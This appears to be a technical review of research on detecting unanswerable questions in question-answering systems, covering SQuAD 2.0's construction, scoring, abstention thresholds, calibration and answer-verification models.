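# Detecting unanswerable questions to prevent hallucination in question-answering systems, from SQuAD 2.0 onward

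## Why a question-answering system must sometimes decline to answer

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Some of these systems work from a passage supplied with the question. Others first search a collection of documents for passages, and large language models can also answer from what they learned in training. All of them tend to produce an answer even when they have no supported one. Researchers call this hallucination, which here means giving a definite answer that is false or that the text supplied with the question does not support. A system can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer, with a reply such as "no answer" or "I don't know". But a system that declines every question is useless, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to decline. Since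 2018, much of the research has gone into recognising unanswerable questions, the ones with no supported answer.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a new version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that paid workers wrote to look answerable. For example, one passage on the history of the Endangered Species Act lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but the passage does not include the name.

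Rajpurkar and colleagues had in mind systems called readers, which take a question and a passage and select a stretch of the passage, called a span, as the answer. Suppose a reader has no way to decline. The question calls for the name of a legal instrument, and the passage contains two, both belonging to something else. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the natural choice because it is the right type of thing and appears a few words away from the whales. The worker who wrote the question marked that phrase as the tempting wrong answer. It is fluent and specific, and a user who had not read the passage would have no reason to doubt it.

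Rajpurkar and colleagues trace the fault to the first version of SQuAD, in which every question had an answer in the passage. A model could do well by choosing the span most related to the question, without checking that the text entailed it. The reader's probabilities don't prevent this error either. If they sum to one over the spans in the passage, a high probability means only that one span scored higher than the others, and here all of them are wrong. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats such errors as correct-looking replies to a different question from the one the user asked. That description fits this case well, because "Bald Eagle Protection Act" would correctly answer a question about the 1940 law.

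### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

Imagine that a system has to answer every question. Each question then falls under one of three letters, which the later sections also use:

- **C**: the question has a supported answer, and the system gives it.
- **W**: the question has a supported answer, and the system gives something else.
- **U**: the question has no supported answer, so any definite reply is a hallucination.

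The treaty question is a U (unanswerable). If the worker had asked for the year of the Bald Eagle Protection Act, an answer of "1940" would have made the question a C (correct), and "1929" would have made it a W (wrong). The labels assume the system has to answer, so they still apply when it abstains. Abstaining prevents a hallucination on a W or a U but loses a correct answer on a C.

A better model can correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, but no model can find a supported answer to a question the passage doesn't answer. A language model might recall the missing fact from its training data, but SQuAD 2.0 would still give credit only for abstaining, because the passage itself must support the answer.

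*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds much the same division into a benchmark for language models. One set holds questions that lack a unique answer because they are ambiguous or leave out information. The other holds questions that have a unique answer but that the model under test got wrong. Nobody can label this second set in advance, because its contents depend on the model being tested.

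### Four reasons for having no answer

People say "I can't answer that" for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different replies.

**The answer is missing from the passage.** The treaty question is an example. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for abstention, gives a more pressing one, in which an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. In that paper, a question belongs to this category if further details would make it answerable. The useful response is to ask for the weight, or in the treaty's case to look in another document.

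Some questions have no known answer. *Know Your Limits* (2025), a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, includes the question of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. For such questions, a system must judge what is known in the world, and it can be right to abstain however much text it can consult.

**The question assumes something false.** Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, asked Google their title question in January 2021 and got "Thomas Edison". Asked what year Marie Curie discovered uranium, Bing answered "1896", though she did not discover it. Answering such a question with a name or year implies that the false assumption is true, and replying only "unanswerable" does not correct it. The researchers showed five raters alternative replies to 100 such questions, and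 the raters preferred those that pointed out the false assumption.

**This particular model lacks the answer.** Wen and colleagues give the example of Christoph Schlingensief's occupation, which is on record but may have appeared too rarely in a given model's training data for the model to retain it. The question is answerable, and a wrong reply to it is a W. The sensible next step is to run a search or use a stronger model. Asking the user to clarify would not help, because the question is already clear.

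These categories can overlap. Kim and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages, and attributed 30 of them to a failed presupposition. But they counted a presupposition as failed if nothing on the page stated or implied it, which is a weaker standard than showing it to be false. Another question on the whale passage is a mixed case. It asks which laws faced significant opposition, which assumes that some law did, but the passage reports only that people raised little opposition to the later ones. Kirichenko and colleagues concede that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

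There is still good reason to distinguish the kinds of unanswerable question. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, distinguish missing evidence, where they place the SQuAD 2.0 questions, from false premises and from formally impossible requests, such as the cotangent of −540°, which has no value. They warn against merging these classes because the standard of correctness and the way researchers construct test questions differ between them. Evidence that a method can detect undefined cotangents doesn't show that it can detect when a passage fails to name the treaty a question asks about.

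### Ten questions and a threshold

Most abstaining systems answer if a number reaches a threshold and abstain otherwise. The number is typically an answer confidence, an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. It may come from the probabilities the model gives to words, from repeated samples, or from the model's own statement of its confidence.

The table lists ten questions with invented confidence scores, from highest to lowest. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Each row gives both figures for a system that answers only that question and the ones above it.

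| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | C | 10% | 0% |
| 0.93 | C | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | U | 30% | 33% |
| 0.84 | C | 40% | 25% |
| 0.78 | W | 50% | 40% |
| 0.71 | C | 60% | 33% |
| 0.62 | U | 70% | 43% |
| 0.55 | W | 80% | 50% |
| 0.40 | U | 90% | 56% |
| 0.30 | U | 100% | 60% |

With the threshold at 0.8, the system answers four questions and gets one wrong, a risk of 25%. At 0.5, it answers eight and gets four wrong, a risk of 50%. The one error at 0.8 is the unanswerable question at 0.90. A threshold must be above 0.90 to remove this error, which leaves only two answers, both right, and discards two of the four correct answers given at 0.5.

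*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the plot of risk against coverage the risk-coverage curve. It shows a system's risk and coverage at every possible threshold, but the designer still has to choose a point on it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formalise two ways to choose. One sets a maximum risk and maximises coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimises risk. On the ten questions, a maximum risk of 25% allows at most 40% coverage, while a minimum coverage of 60% means accepting a risk of at least 33%.

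At a threshold of 0.8, the system abstains six times: on three U questions, two W questions and one C question. The scoring scheme in Wen and colleagues' survey groups the W and C cases together as abstentions on questions that had an answer, so only half of the six count as justified. For preventing hallucinations, though, five of the six are useful, because the two abstentions on W questions also held back wrong answers.

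Abstaining below a confidence threshold is a much older idea than machine reading comprehension. C. K. Chow derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), Hellman and Raviv state the rule that a system should reject an input whenever the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should answer only when that probability is above 0.8.

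With those costs, a threshold of 0.8 gives six rejections and one error on the ten questions, for a total of 2.2. Moving the threshold just above 0.90 gives eight rejections and no errors, for a lower total of 1.6. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but the discrepancy has an identifiable source. Chow's rule assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, and it was designed for inputs that belong to one of the available classes, as a smudged letter still does. The question scored at 0.90 has no right answer among the spans, so the true probability that the system's answer is correct is zero.

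### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 0.8 confidence, about 80% of them are correct. The ten confidences here average 0.70 and only four answers are right, so this system is badly overconfident. Most of the excess comes from the four unanswerable questions, where confidence averages about 0.56 and no answer is right. On the six answerable questions, confidence averages 0.80 and 67% of the answers are right, a modest gap. A developer who checked calibration only on answerable questions would miss most of the overconfidence, which would show up once users asked about things the passages did not cover.

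A well-calibrated score can still be useless for abstaining. A system that reported 0.4 for all ten questions would match its overall success rate exactly, but no threshold could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A useful score tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It requires no choice of threshold, and halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

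The AUROC for correct answers against everything else is computed by pairing each of the four C questions with each of the six others. The C question has the higher confidence in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. The same ten confidences give lower values for other pairs of classes. For answerable against unanswerable questions (C and W together against U), the AUROC is 19 out of 24, or 0.79. For W against U it is five out of eight, or 0.63, which is not far above guessing. An AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows which two classes it compares. The numbers in this example are invented, but experiments on models' internal activations have also found W and U hard to separate.

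Detecting every unanswerable question is also not enough, because it doesn't prevent wrong answers to answerable ones. With a perfect detector and no confidence threshold, the system would decline all four U questions, including the one at 0.90, and keep all four correct answers. But it would also give both W answers, so its risk would be two in six, or 33%, which is higher than the 25% achieved with the 0.8 threshold alone.

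In their formal account of abstention, Wen and colleagues write answerability as a function of the query alone and confidence as a function of the query and the model's response. They note that answerability is hard to model as confidence. In the ten-question example, the detector and the confidence threshold work best together. With the perfect detector and a threshold of 0.7 on the remaining questions, the system answers five questions, keeping all four correct answers and making one mistake, the wrong answer with confidence 0.78.

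## How SQuAD 2.0 was built and what the first systems scored

Training or testing a detector for unanswerable questions requires many such questions. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), one of the most widely used reading benchmarks, had none until SQuAD 2.0 added them in 2018. In SQuAD 2.0, a question is unanswerable if the given paragraph doesn't support an answer, even if another source does.

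### Shortcuts in SQuAD 1.1

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked paid workers to read Wikipedia paragraphs, write up to five questions about each, and highlight the answers in the text. Each of the 107,785 questions therefore came with a span of the paragraph that answered it. This was also true of SQuAD 1.1, the version on which later systems competed.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes a shortcut that exploits the guarantee that the passage contains an answer. A system can look for a span that is of the type the question calls for and is close to words from the question. In the paper's example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by a range of years in brackets, and the years next to the church's name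 are the right answer. A system can find them without working out what the years refer to, and it would select them even if they were the years of a siege.

Word matching alone can often find the sentence that contains the answer to a SQuAD question. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, ranked the sentences of each passage by the words they shared with the question, giving more weight to words that few sentences contained. The top-ranked sentence contained the answer for 79.4% of the questions in SQuAD's development set.

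*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed how fragile this kind of success is. Jia and Liang added to each passage one sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gave the answer as John Elway. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell by 13 points on the same test, and Jia and Liang attribute most of that drop to ordinary mistakes.

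The problem is worse when a passage has no answer. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) compared a reader's scores across several paragraphs. For the question "Who was Warsz?", the reader scored the correct answer, "nobleman", below "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", which it found in a paragraph about famous people born in Warsaw. Clark and Gardner suggest two causes. First, if every training paragraph contains an answer, a shortcut such as choosing a person for a who-question works far more often than it should. Second, a reader converts span scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total for the paragraph. Adding the same number to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged, so training on one paragraph at a time does not fix the scores' overall level, and scores from different paragraphs may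 not be comparable.

### Relevance and a plausible wrong answer

Unanswerable questions would not help much if a model could spot them by a new shortcut, so Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for those in SQuAD 2.0.

An unanswerable question must look relevant to the paragraph. Otherwise a system could abstain whenever the two share few words, without understanding either.

The paragraph must also contain a plausible wrong answer, a span of the type the question calls for. Suppose the question is which company was founded in 1992. If the paragraph mentions no company, a system can abstain for that reason alone, but if it mentions a company founded in another year, the system has to check the date.

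Researchers already had several ways to obtain unanswerable questions, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found fault with each.

**Distant supervision** derives labels from an existing database instead of having people write them. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) used it to pair a question about one fact with a sentence stating a different fact about the same person or thing. For example, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence saying that she was Chancellor of Germany, which mentions nobody a reader could mistake for her husband. The method produced over 2 million unanswerable pairs. When Levy and colleagues inspected 40 of them, only 14 had a wrong answer of the right type, such as a question about John McCain's wife paired with a sentence about his running mate, Sarah Palin. The figure that 65% of this dataset's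 unanswerable questions have no plausible answer comes from the other 26. Their system wrongly answered two of the 14 harder pairs and one of the 26 easier ones, as expected, but three errors are very little evidence that plausible wrong answers make a pair harder.

Clark and Gardner paired SQuAD questions with other paragraphs from the same article. They ranked the paragraphs by TF-IDF, which measures word overlap and gives more weight to words that few paragraphs contain, and sampled from the top four. SQuAD articles average about 43 paragraphs, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the best matches in such a small pool were often not very relevant. The chosen paragraph might not contain a plausible answer. It may even state the correct answer in other words, which makes the "unanswerable" label wrong.

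For the NewsQA dataset, Trischler and colleagues had workers write questions after seeing only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. Other workers then looked for the answers in the full text. This is closer to how people ask questions when they want to know something. But workers agreed that the article had no answer for only 9.5% of the 119,633 questions, or about 11,400, and they reached no agreement on another 4.5%. Trischler and colleagues left both groups out of their experiments. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of the 9.5% did have answers and that others were out of scope, such as requests for a summary.

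To write their distracting sentences, Jia and Liang first altered the question with a rule-based program. It replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and replaced names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The original paragraph usually doesn't answer the altered question. Rajpurkar and colleagues object that such questions lack variety because the program makes only a few kinds of change.

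### How workers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers on Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform, to write unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0. Each task covered an entire SQuAD 1.1 article. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions that mentioned people, places or things in the paragraph but that it could not answer. The worker then highlighted a plausible wrong answer to each question. Workers were shown the paragraph's SQuAD 1.1 questions as examples.

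In the instructions' worked example, the original question asks what decentralisation is according to the United Nations Development Programme, and the paragraph answers it. Replacing the Programme with "the local government" makes the question unanswerable, because the paragraph mentions local government but gives no definition from it. The Programme's definition serves as the plausible wrong answer. A program could also swap names, but here the replacement comes from the same paragraph, so counting the words shared by the question and the paragraph would not reveal the change.

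The researchers recommended that workers spend seven minutes on each paragraph and paid them $10.50 an hour, or about $1.23 a paragraph. The SQuAD 1.1 workers had four minutes at $9 an hour, or 60 cents a paragraph. Some workers had trouble with the new task and quit partway through an article, so the researchers discarded all questions from anyone who had written 25 or fewer on that article. They applied the same filter to the SQuAD 1.1 questions, which reduced the answerable training questions from 87,599 to 86,821.

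The finished dataset has 53,775 unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues called it SQuADRun in the conference version of their paper and later renamed it SQuAD 2.0. They kept SQuAD 1.1's split of articles into training, development and test sets, but dropped development and test articles for which they had collected no unanswerable questions.

| Split | All questions | Unanswerable | Share | Articles with unanswerable questions |
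|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% | 285 of 442 |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% | 35 of 35 |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% | 28 of 28 |

A model is therefore trained on a set where one in three questions is unanswerable and tested on one where almost half are. Without correction for this difference, it may answer too often.

### Types of unanswerable question

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions from the development set and sorted them by what made each one unanswerable.

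| Type | Share | What the paragraph states | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource high-risk preparations | Which pharmacy functions nobody has ever outsourced |
| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforest spread | Whose extinction led rainforests to decline |
| Entity swap | 21% | A projected sea-level rise from the Third Assessment Report | The projection in the fourth report |
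| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels | What BSkyB gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city | After which battle they left Jacksonville for good |
| Other neutral | 24% | A variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death | Who discovered *Y. pestis* |
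| Answerable | 7% | An answer to the question | A question that the worker wrongly thought unanswerable |

For 69 of the 100 questions, the paragraph contains something close to what the question asks about, but a decisive detail differs. Only the 24 "other neutral" questions are like the one about the 1937 treaty's name, where the paragraph leaves out the fact asked for.

Other researchers have categorized the questions differently. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, examined 230 unanswerable questions from 50 development passages. Of these, 21.3% contain a claim that the passage contradicts. Another 21.3% are "entity salad", questions that jumble real or invented names and that no passage could answer. Only 16.1% ask for information that the passage might well have included. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) treats every category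 in the original table but one as a form of invalid premise. The rainforest question fits because it presupposes a decline that the passage does not report.

Du and Hu place all of SQuAD 2.0 under missing evidence, but by Yatskar's figures about a fifth of it consists of questions with false premises. This disagreement matters when researchers use SQuAD 2.0 to represent a single kind of unanswerable question. The two kinds need different replies, but a system gets the same credit on SQuAD 2.0 for "no answer" in both cases.

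### Questions that did have answers

The 7% in the last row of the table are errors in the dataset. Yatskar found a higher rate, judging 10.9% of the 230 questions answerable, but with samples this small, the two estimates are compatible.

These errors limit the score a perfect reader could reach, because it would find the answer to each mislabelled question and receive no credit. If the test set has the same share of errors as the development samples, a perfect reader would lose 3.4 points out of 100 at an error rate of 7% and 5.3 points at a rate of 10.9%. Its maximum score would then be roughly 95 to 97.

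### How the benchmark scores an answer

SQuAD uses two scores, exact match and F1, which both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act" and the system returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940", four of the six returned words are correct, so precision is 4/6. The answer includes all four reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.8 here, while exact match is 0. A question with several reference answers gets the highest F1 among them, and the dataset score is the average over all questions, out of 100.

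On an unanswerable question, a system scores 1 on both measures if it abstains and 0 if it gives any answer. It also scores 0 if it abstains on an answerable question.

It follows that a program can score well above zero without reading anything. If it abstains on every test question, it earns 1 on each of the 4,332 unanswerable questions and 0 on the other 4,530:

(4,332 × 1 + 4,530 × 0) ÷ 8,862 = 0.489, or 48.9 out of 100.

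A system that never abstains can score at most 51.1, even if it answers all 4,530 answerable questions perfectly. The best reader in the 2018 experiments had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. If it did equally well on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0 and never abstained, it would score about 44, less than a program that always abstains.

SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule rewards a system for recognising unanswerable questions, but gives it no reason to withhold most of its wrong answers to answerable ones (the W cases in the ten-question example). On an answerable question, a completely wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, while a partly correct answer gets some credit.

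### Results in 2018

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three existing reading-comprehension models: BiDAF-No-Answer, from Levy and colleagues; DocQA, from Clark and Gardner; and DocQA with ELMo, whose representation of each word depends on the surrounding text. All three estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained when that probability exceeded a threshold tuned on the development set.

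| System | SQuAD 1.1 test F1 | SQuAD 2.0 test F1 | SQuAD 2.0 test exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | – | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | 86.9 |

On SQuAD 2.0, the best system scored 17.4 points above a program that always abstains and 23.2 points below humans. The same design had trailed humans by only 5.4 points on SQuAD 1.1. Being better at finding answers did not reliably improve scores on the new dataset, since DocQA beat BiDAF-No-Answer by 3.7 points on SQuAD 1.1 but by only 0.2 on SQuAD 2.0.

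Some of the shortfall came from how the researchers had set up the model. Yatskar trained another implementation of the best model and reached 70.5 F1 on the development set, compared with 67.6 for the original. Yatskar thought better tuning was the likely reason. Training the model on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, before SQuAD 2.0 raised the score to 72.5, still far below the human score of 89.0 on the development set.

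To measure human accuracy, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired additional workers to answer every development and test question. Each worker saw a whole article, with the answerable and unanswerable questions for each paragraph shuffled together, and either highlighted an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. The researchers told workers to expect both kinds in every paragraph and to spend about a minute on each question. They collected an average of 4.8 responses per question and took the majority choice. They broke ties in favour of answering, and in favour of shorter answers.

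For SQuAD 1.1, by contrast, the human score came from comparing one worker's answer to each question with the other workers' answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that this probably underestimates human accuracy. A majority vote would have raised the human score on SQuAD 1.1, so the growth in the gap between humans and machines from 5.4 to 23.2 points somewhat overstates how much harder the new questions were for machines. The difference in method is unlikely to explain most of that growth, because the human score on SQuAD 1.1 was already 91.2 and could rise by less than nine points.

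### Were the written questions worth the cost?

Programs can generate unanswerable questions at almost no cost, so Rajpurkar and colleagues tested whether those written by workers were harder. They trained the three readers on SQuAD 1.1 questions and automatically generated unanswerable ones, using only the 285 training articles for which workers had written unanswerable questions. They tested the readers on the answerable questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set, mixed with about as many automatically generated unanswerable ones.

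DocQA with ELMo scored 89.6 F1 when the unanswerable questions came from rule-based edits, 83.0 when they came from TF-IDF pairing, and 67.6 when crowdworkers wrote them. The other two models also scored highest with the rule-based questions and lowest with the crowdworkers' questions.

Surprisingly, the rule-based questions were the easiest, although they largely meet both requirements. The program changes a few words of a question about the same paragraph, so the question still looks relevant, and the original answer is still there as a plausible wrong one. They were probably easy because a reader trained on thousands of questions altered by the same few rules can learn to recognise the alterations. Meeting both requirements blocks the two known shortcuts, but a reader can still learn a new one if all the unanswerable questions are made the same way.

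Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked whether the plausible wrong answers misled the systems. For every unanswerable question in the development set that a system had answered, they compared its answer with the plausible wrong answer that the worker had highlighted. The two matched exactly in 48.6% of cases for BiDAF-No-Answer, 55.0% for DocQA and 54.9% for DocQA with ELMo. Chance cannot explain these rates, since phrases that Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues picked at random from SQuAD paragraphs matched the reference answer about 1% of the time.

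People also chose the highlighted spans, which exactly matched 46.4% of their answers to unanswerable questions. Some of those answers may have been correct, since the question could have been mislabelled as unanswerable.

Systems overtook the human score on SQuAD 2.0 within a year. Stanford University keeps the test set secret, runs submitted systems on it and publishes the scores on a leaderboard, which lists the three original systems under 30 May 2018. In November 2018, a system based on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 83.1 F1. On 20 March 2019, a combination of BERT-based models scored 89.47, above the human score of 89.45. The leading entry, from June 2021, scored 93.2. If the estimates of mislabelled questions are right, a perfect system could score only two or three points more, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish better systems.

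## No-answer scores, tuned thresholds and answer verifiers

A reader model scores the possibility that the passage contains no answer, and compares this no-answer score with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. Developers train the score on labelled questions and usually set the threshold afterwards, on development data. Some systems add a verifier, which checks a proposed answer before the system gives it. The systems below all used SQuAD 2.0, where an answer counts as supported only if the given paragraph supports it.

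### A no-answer score that competes with the spans

A typical reader gives each word of the passage a start score and an end score. A span's score is the start score of its first word plus the end score of its last. To let their reader abstain, Clark and Gardner had it compute one more number, *z*, and entered that number alongside the spans in the softmax, the calculation that converts a reader's scores into probabilities. The loss for one training question is:

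loss = −ln (N ÷ D)

N = (1 − δ) × exp(z) + δ × exp(s(a, b))

D = exp(z) + the sum of exp(s(i, j)) over all spans

Here s(i, j) is the score of the span from word *i* to word *j*, (a, b) is the correct span, and δ is 1 if the question is answerable and 0 if it is not. Clark and Gardner print the span score as a product of the start and end scores, but their derivation holds only for a sum.

On an unanswerable question, only exp(*z*) remains in *N*, so training raises *z* and lowers the score of every span. On an answerable question, the correct span's term replaces exp(*z*) in *N*, so training lowers *z* and the scores of the wrong spans.

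Including *z* in the total also removes one of the faults that Clark and Gardner found in ordinary readers, whose span scores had no fixed overall level. Adding 2 to every span score now multiplies the odds of an answer against no answer by *e*², or about 7, so the overall level affects the loss.

The reader computes *z* from three summaries of the passage. The first gives most weight to words likely to start the answer, the second to words likely to end it, and the third uses weights that the model learns separately. A small two-layer network turns these summaries into a single number.

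### BERT's threshold rule

BERT reads the question and the passage as one sequence, with a special classification token in front. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model to treat each unanswerable question as having an answer that starts and ends on that token. This required no additional network. The model already learns a start vector and an end vector, and it scores a word as the start or end of an answer by taking the dot product of the corresponding vector with the word's final hidden state. The no-answer score is the sum of the two dot products for the classification token.

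At test time, the system gives its best span as the answer only if

best span score > no-answer score + τ

where τ is a threshold that Devlin and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on the development set.

Suppose the no-answer score is 4.0 and the best span scores 5.2. With τ at 0, the span must score above 4.0, so the system answers. With τ at 1.5, the span must score above 5.5, so the system abstains, even though the passage, the question and the model's scores are the same.

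Softmax probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the score, so if the span's score is 1.2 higher than the "no answer" score, the model assigns the span about 3.3 times the probability of "no answer". With τ set to 1.5, the system answers only when that ratio is above about 4.5.

BERT's rule compares "no answer" with the single best span, whereas the 2018 readers of Rajpurkar and colleagues abstained when the total probability of "no answer" was too high. If a model gives "no answer" a probability of 0.31 and three different spans 0.23 each, it estimates a 69% chance that the question is answerable, and a reader that abstains only when "no answer" exceeds 0.5 would answer. BERT's rule with τ at 0 abstains, because 0.23 is less than 0.31. That abstention reflects uncertainty about which span is right, so a user who took it to mean that the passage has no answer would probably be mistaken.

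### Why the threshold has to move

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than taking the most probable option. They suggested this might be because the proportion of unanswerable questions differed between training and testing.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a question is unanswerable equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often such a question and passage occur among unanswerable questions as among answerable ones. The prior odds are the number of unanswerable questions in the dataset divided by the number of answerable ones, which is 0.50 in the training set (43,498 ÷ 86,821), 1.00 in the development set (5,945 ÷ 5,928) and 0.96 in the test set (4,332 ÷ 4,530).

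A model that has learned the training data perfectly will therefore underestimate the odds that a question is unanswerable by a factor of about two. If it estimates the probability as one in three, the correct figure is one in two. Reader scores are on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the odds means adding ln 2, about 0.69, to the no-answer score, or equivalently setting τ to 0.69. The exact figure for the test set is 0.65. The example span, which leads by 1.2, would still pass, but a span with a lead of 0.5 would not.

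This calculation assumes that the training and test sets differ only in their proportions of answerable and unanswerable questions, and that each kind of question is similar in both sets. SQuAD 2.0 does not quite satisfy this, because 157 of the 442 training articles have no unanswerable questions, while every development and test article has some. If the answerable questions are spread evenly over the training articles, about 44% of the questions in the other 285 are unanswerable. A model that could distinguish the two groups of articles would need a smaller correction. The calculation also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate before the correction. Searching for the best threshold on development data requires neither assumption.

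Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, trained a classifier to output values near 1 for answerable questions and near 0 for unanswerable ones. (Their text describes the output the other way round, but the loss function and the effect of changing the threshold both fit this reading.) If the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions is twice as high in training as in testing, the classifier's odds need halving, so the threshold for judging a question answerable should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Sun and colleagues raised theirs from 0.5 to 0.7, close to the predicted 2/3, and overall F1 improved slightly.

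### What a threshold tuned for F1 optimises

Under SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule, the expected score for abstaining is the probability that the question is unanswerable. The expected score for answering is the expected F1 of the chosen span, counting F1 as zero if the passage has no answer. A system therefore maximizes its expected score by answering whenever the expected F1 of its best span is greater than the probability that the question is unanswerable.

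If no wrong span shares any words with the right one, a span's expected F1 is the probability that it is right. BERT's rule then has the same form as the best-scoring policy, with τ correcting for the change in proportions. The table applies the policy to three invented questions.

| Probability unanswerable | Probability span is right | Probability span is wrong, though an answer exists | Best-scoring choice | Chance that an answer would be wrong |
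|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Answer | 65% |
| 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 | Abstain | 56% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Answer | 90% |

On the first question, answering earns 0.35 on average and abstaining earns 0.30, so the policy is to answer, even though the answer will be wrong 65% of the time. In 30 of every 100 such cases the passage has no answer, and in another 35 it has one that the system missed. With partial credit, answering would earn 0.42 if the wrong spans in those 35 cases had an average F1 of 0.2.

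The policy abstains on the second question, even though an answer there would be more likely to be right than on the first. It answers the third, even though that answer would almost certainly be wrong, because the question very probably has an answer, so abstaining would earn almost nothing. A model with more accurate probabilities would not change this behaviour, since the policy already assumes that all the probabilities are correct.

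The ten questions from the first section show the same thing for a whole dataset. A system that abstains on all ten scores 4, one point for each unanswerable question. Lowering the threshold one question at a time adds a point for each C, removes one for each U, and leaves the score unchanged for each W. The score peaks at 7, when the system answers six questions and gets two wrong. If it answers only the top two questions, it scores 6 with no errors. A developer who tunes for the benchmark would accept a 33% risk to gain one point.

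A threshold tuned in this way maximises a benchmark score but does not cap hallucinations. To cap them, a developer would have to set the threshold on a well-calibrated probability that the answer is right. Deducting points for errors would also change which policy scores best.

### Three ways to check an answer

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) objected in *Read + Verify* that readers with a no-answer score never check whether the passage supports the answer they select. They built a separate verifier that compares the question with the sentence containing the answer. That sentence is often enough for the check. In the rainforest question, for example, the sentence containing the tempting answer describes rainforests spreading, not declining.

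The verifier needs a proposed answer for every question, even an unanswerable one. Hu and colleagues therefore gave the reader a second set of start and end scores and trained these scores on all questions, using the workers' plausible wrong answers as the correct spans for the unanswerable ones. They also added a loss that trains *z* outside the shared softmax, because softmax probabilities sum to one and a reader that is overconfident about a span gives "no answer" too little probability. The reader's full loss was Clark and Gardner's loss, plus 0.3 times the span loss, plus the separate no-answer loss.

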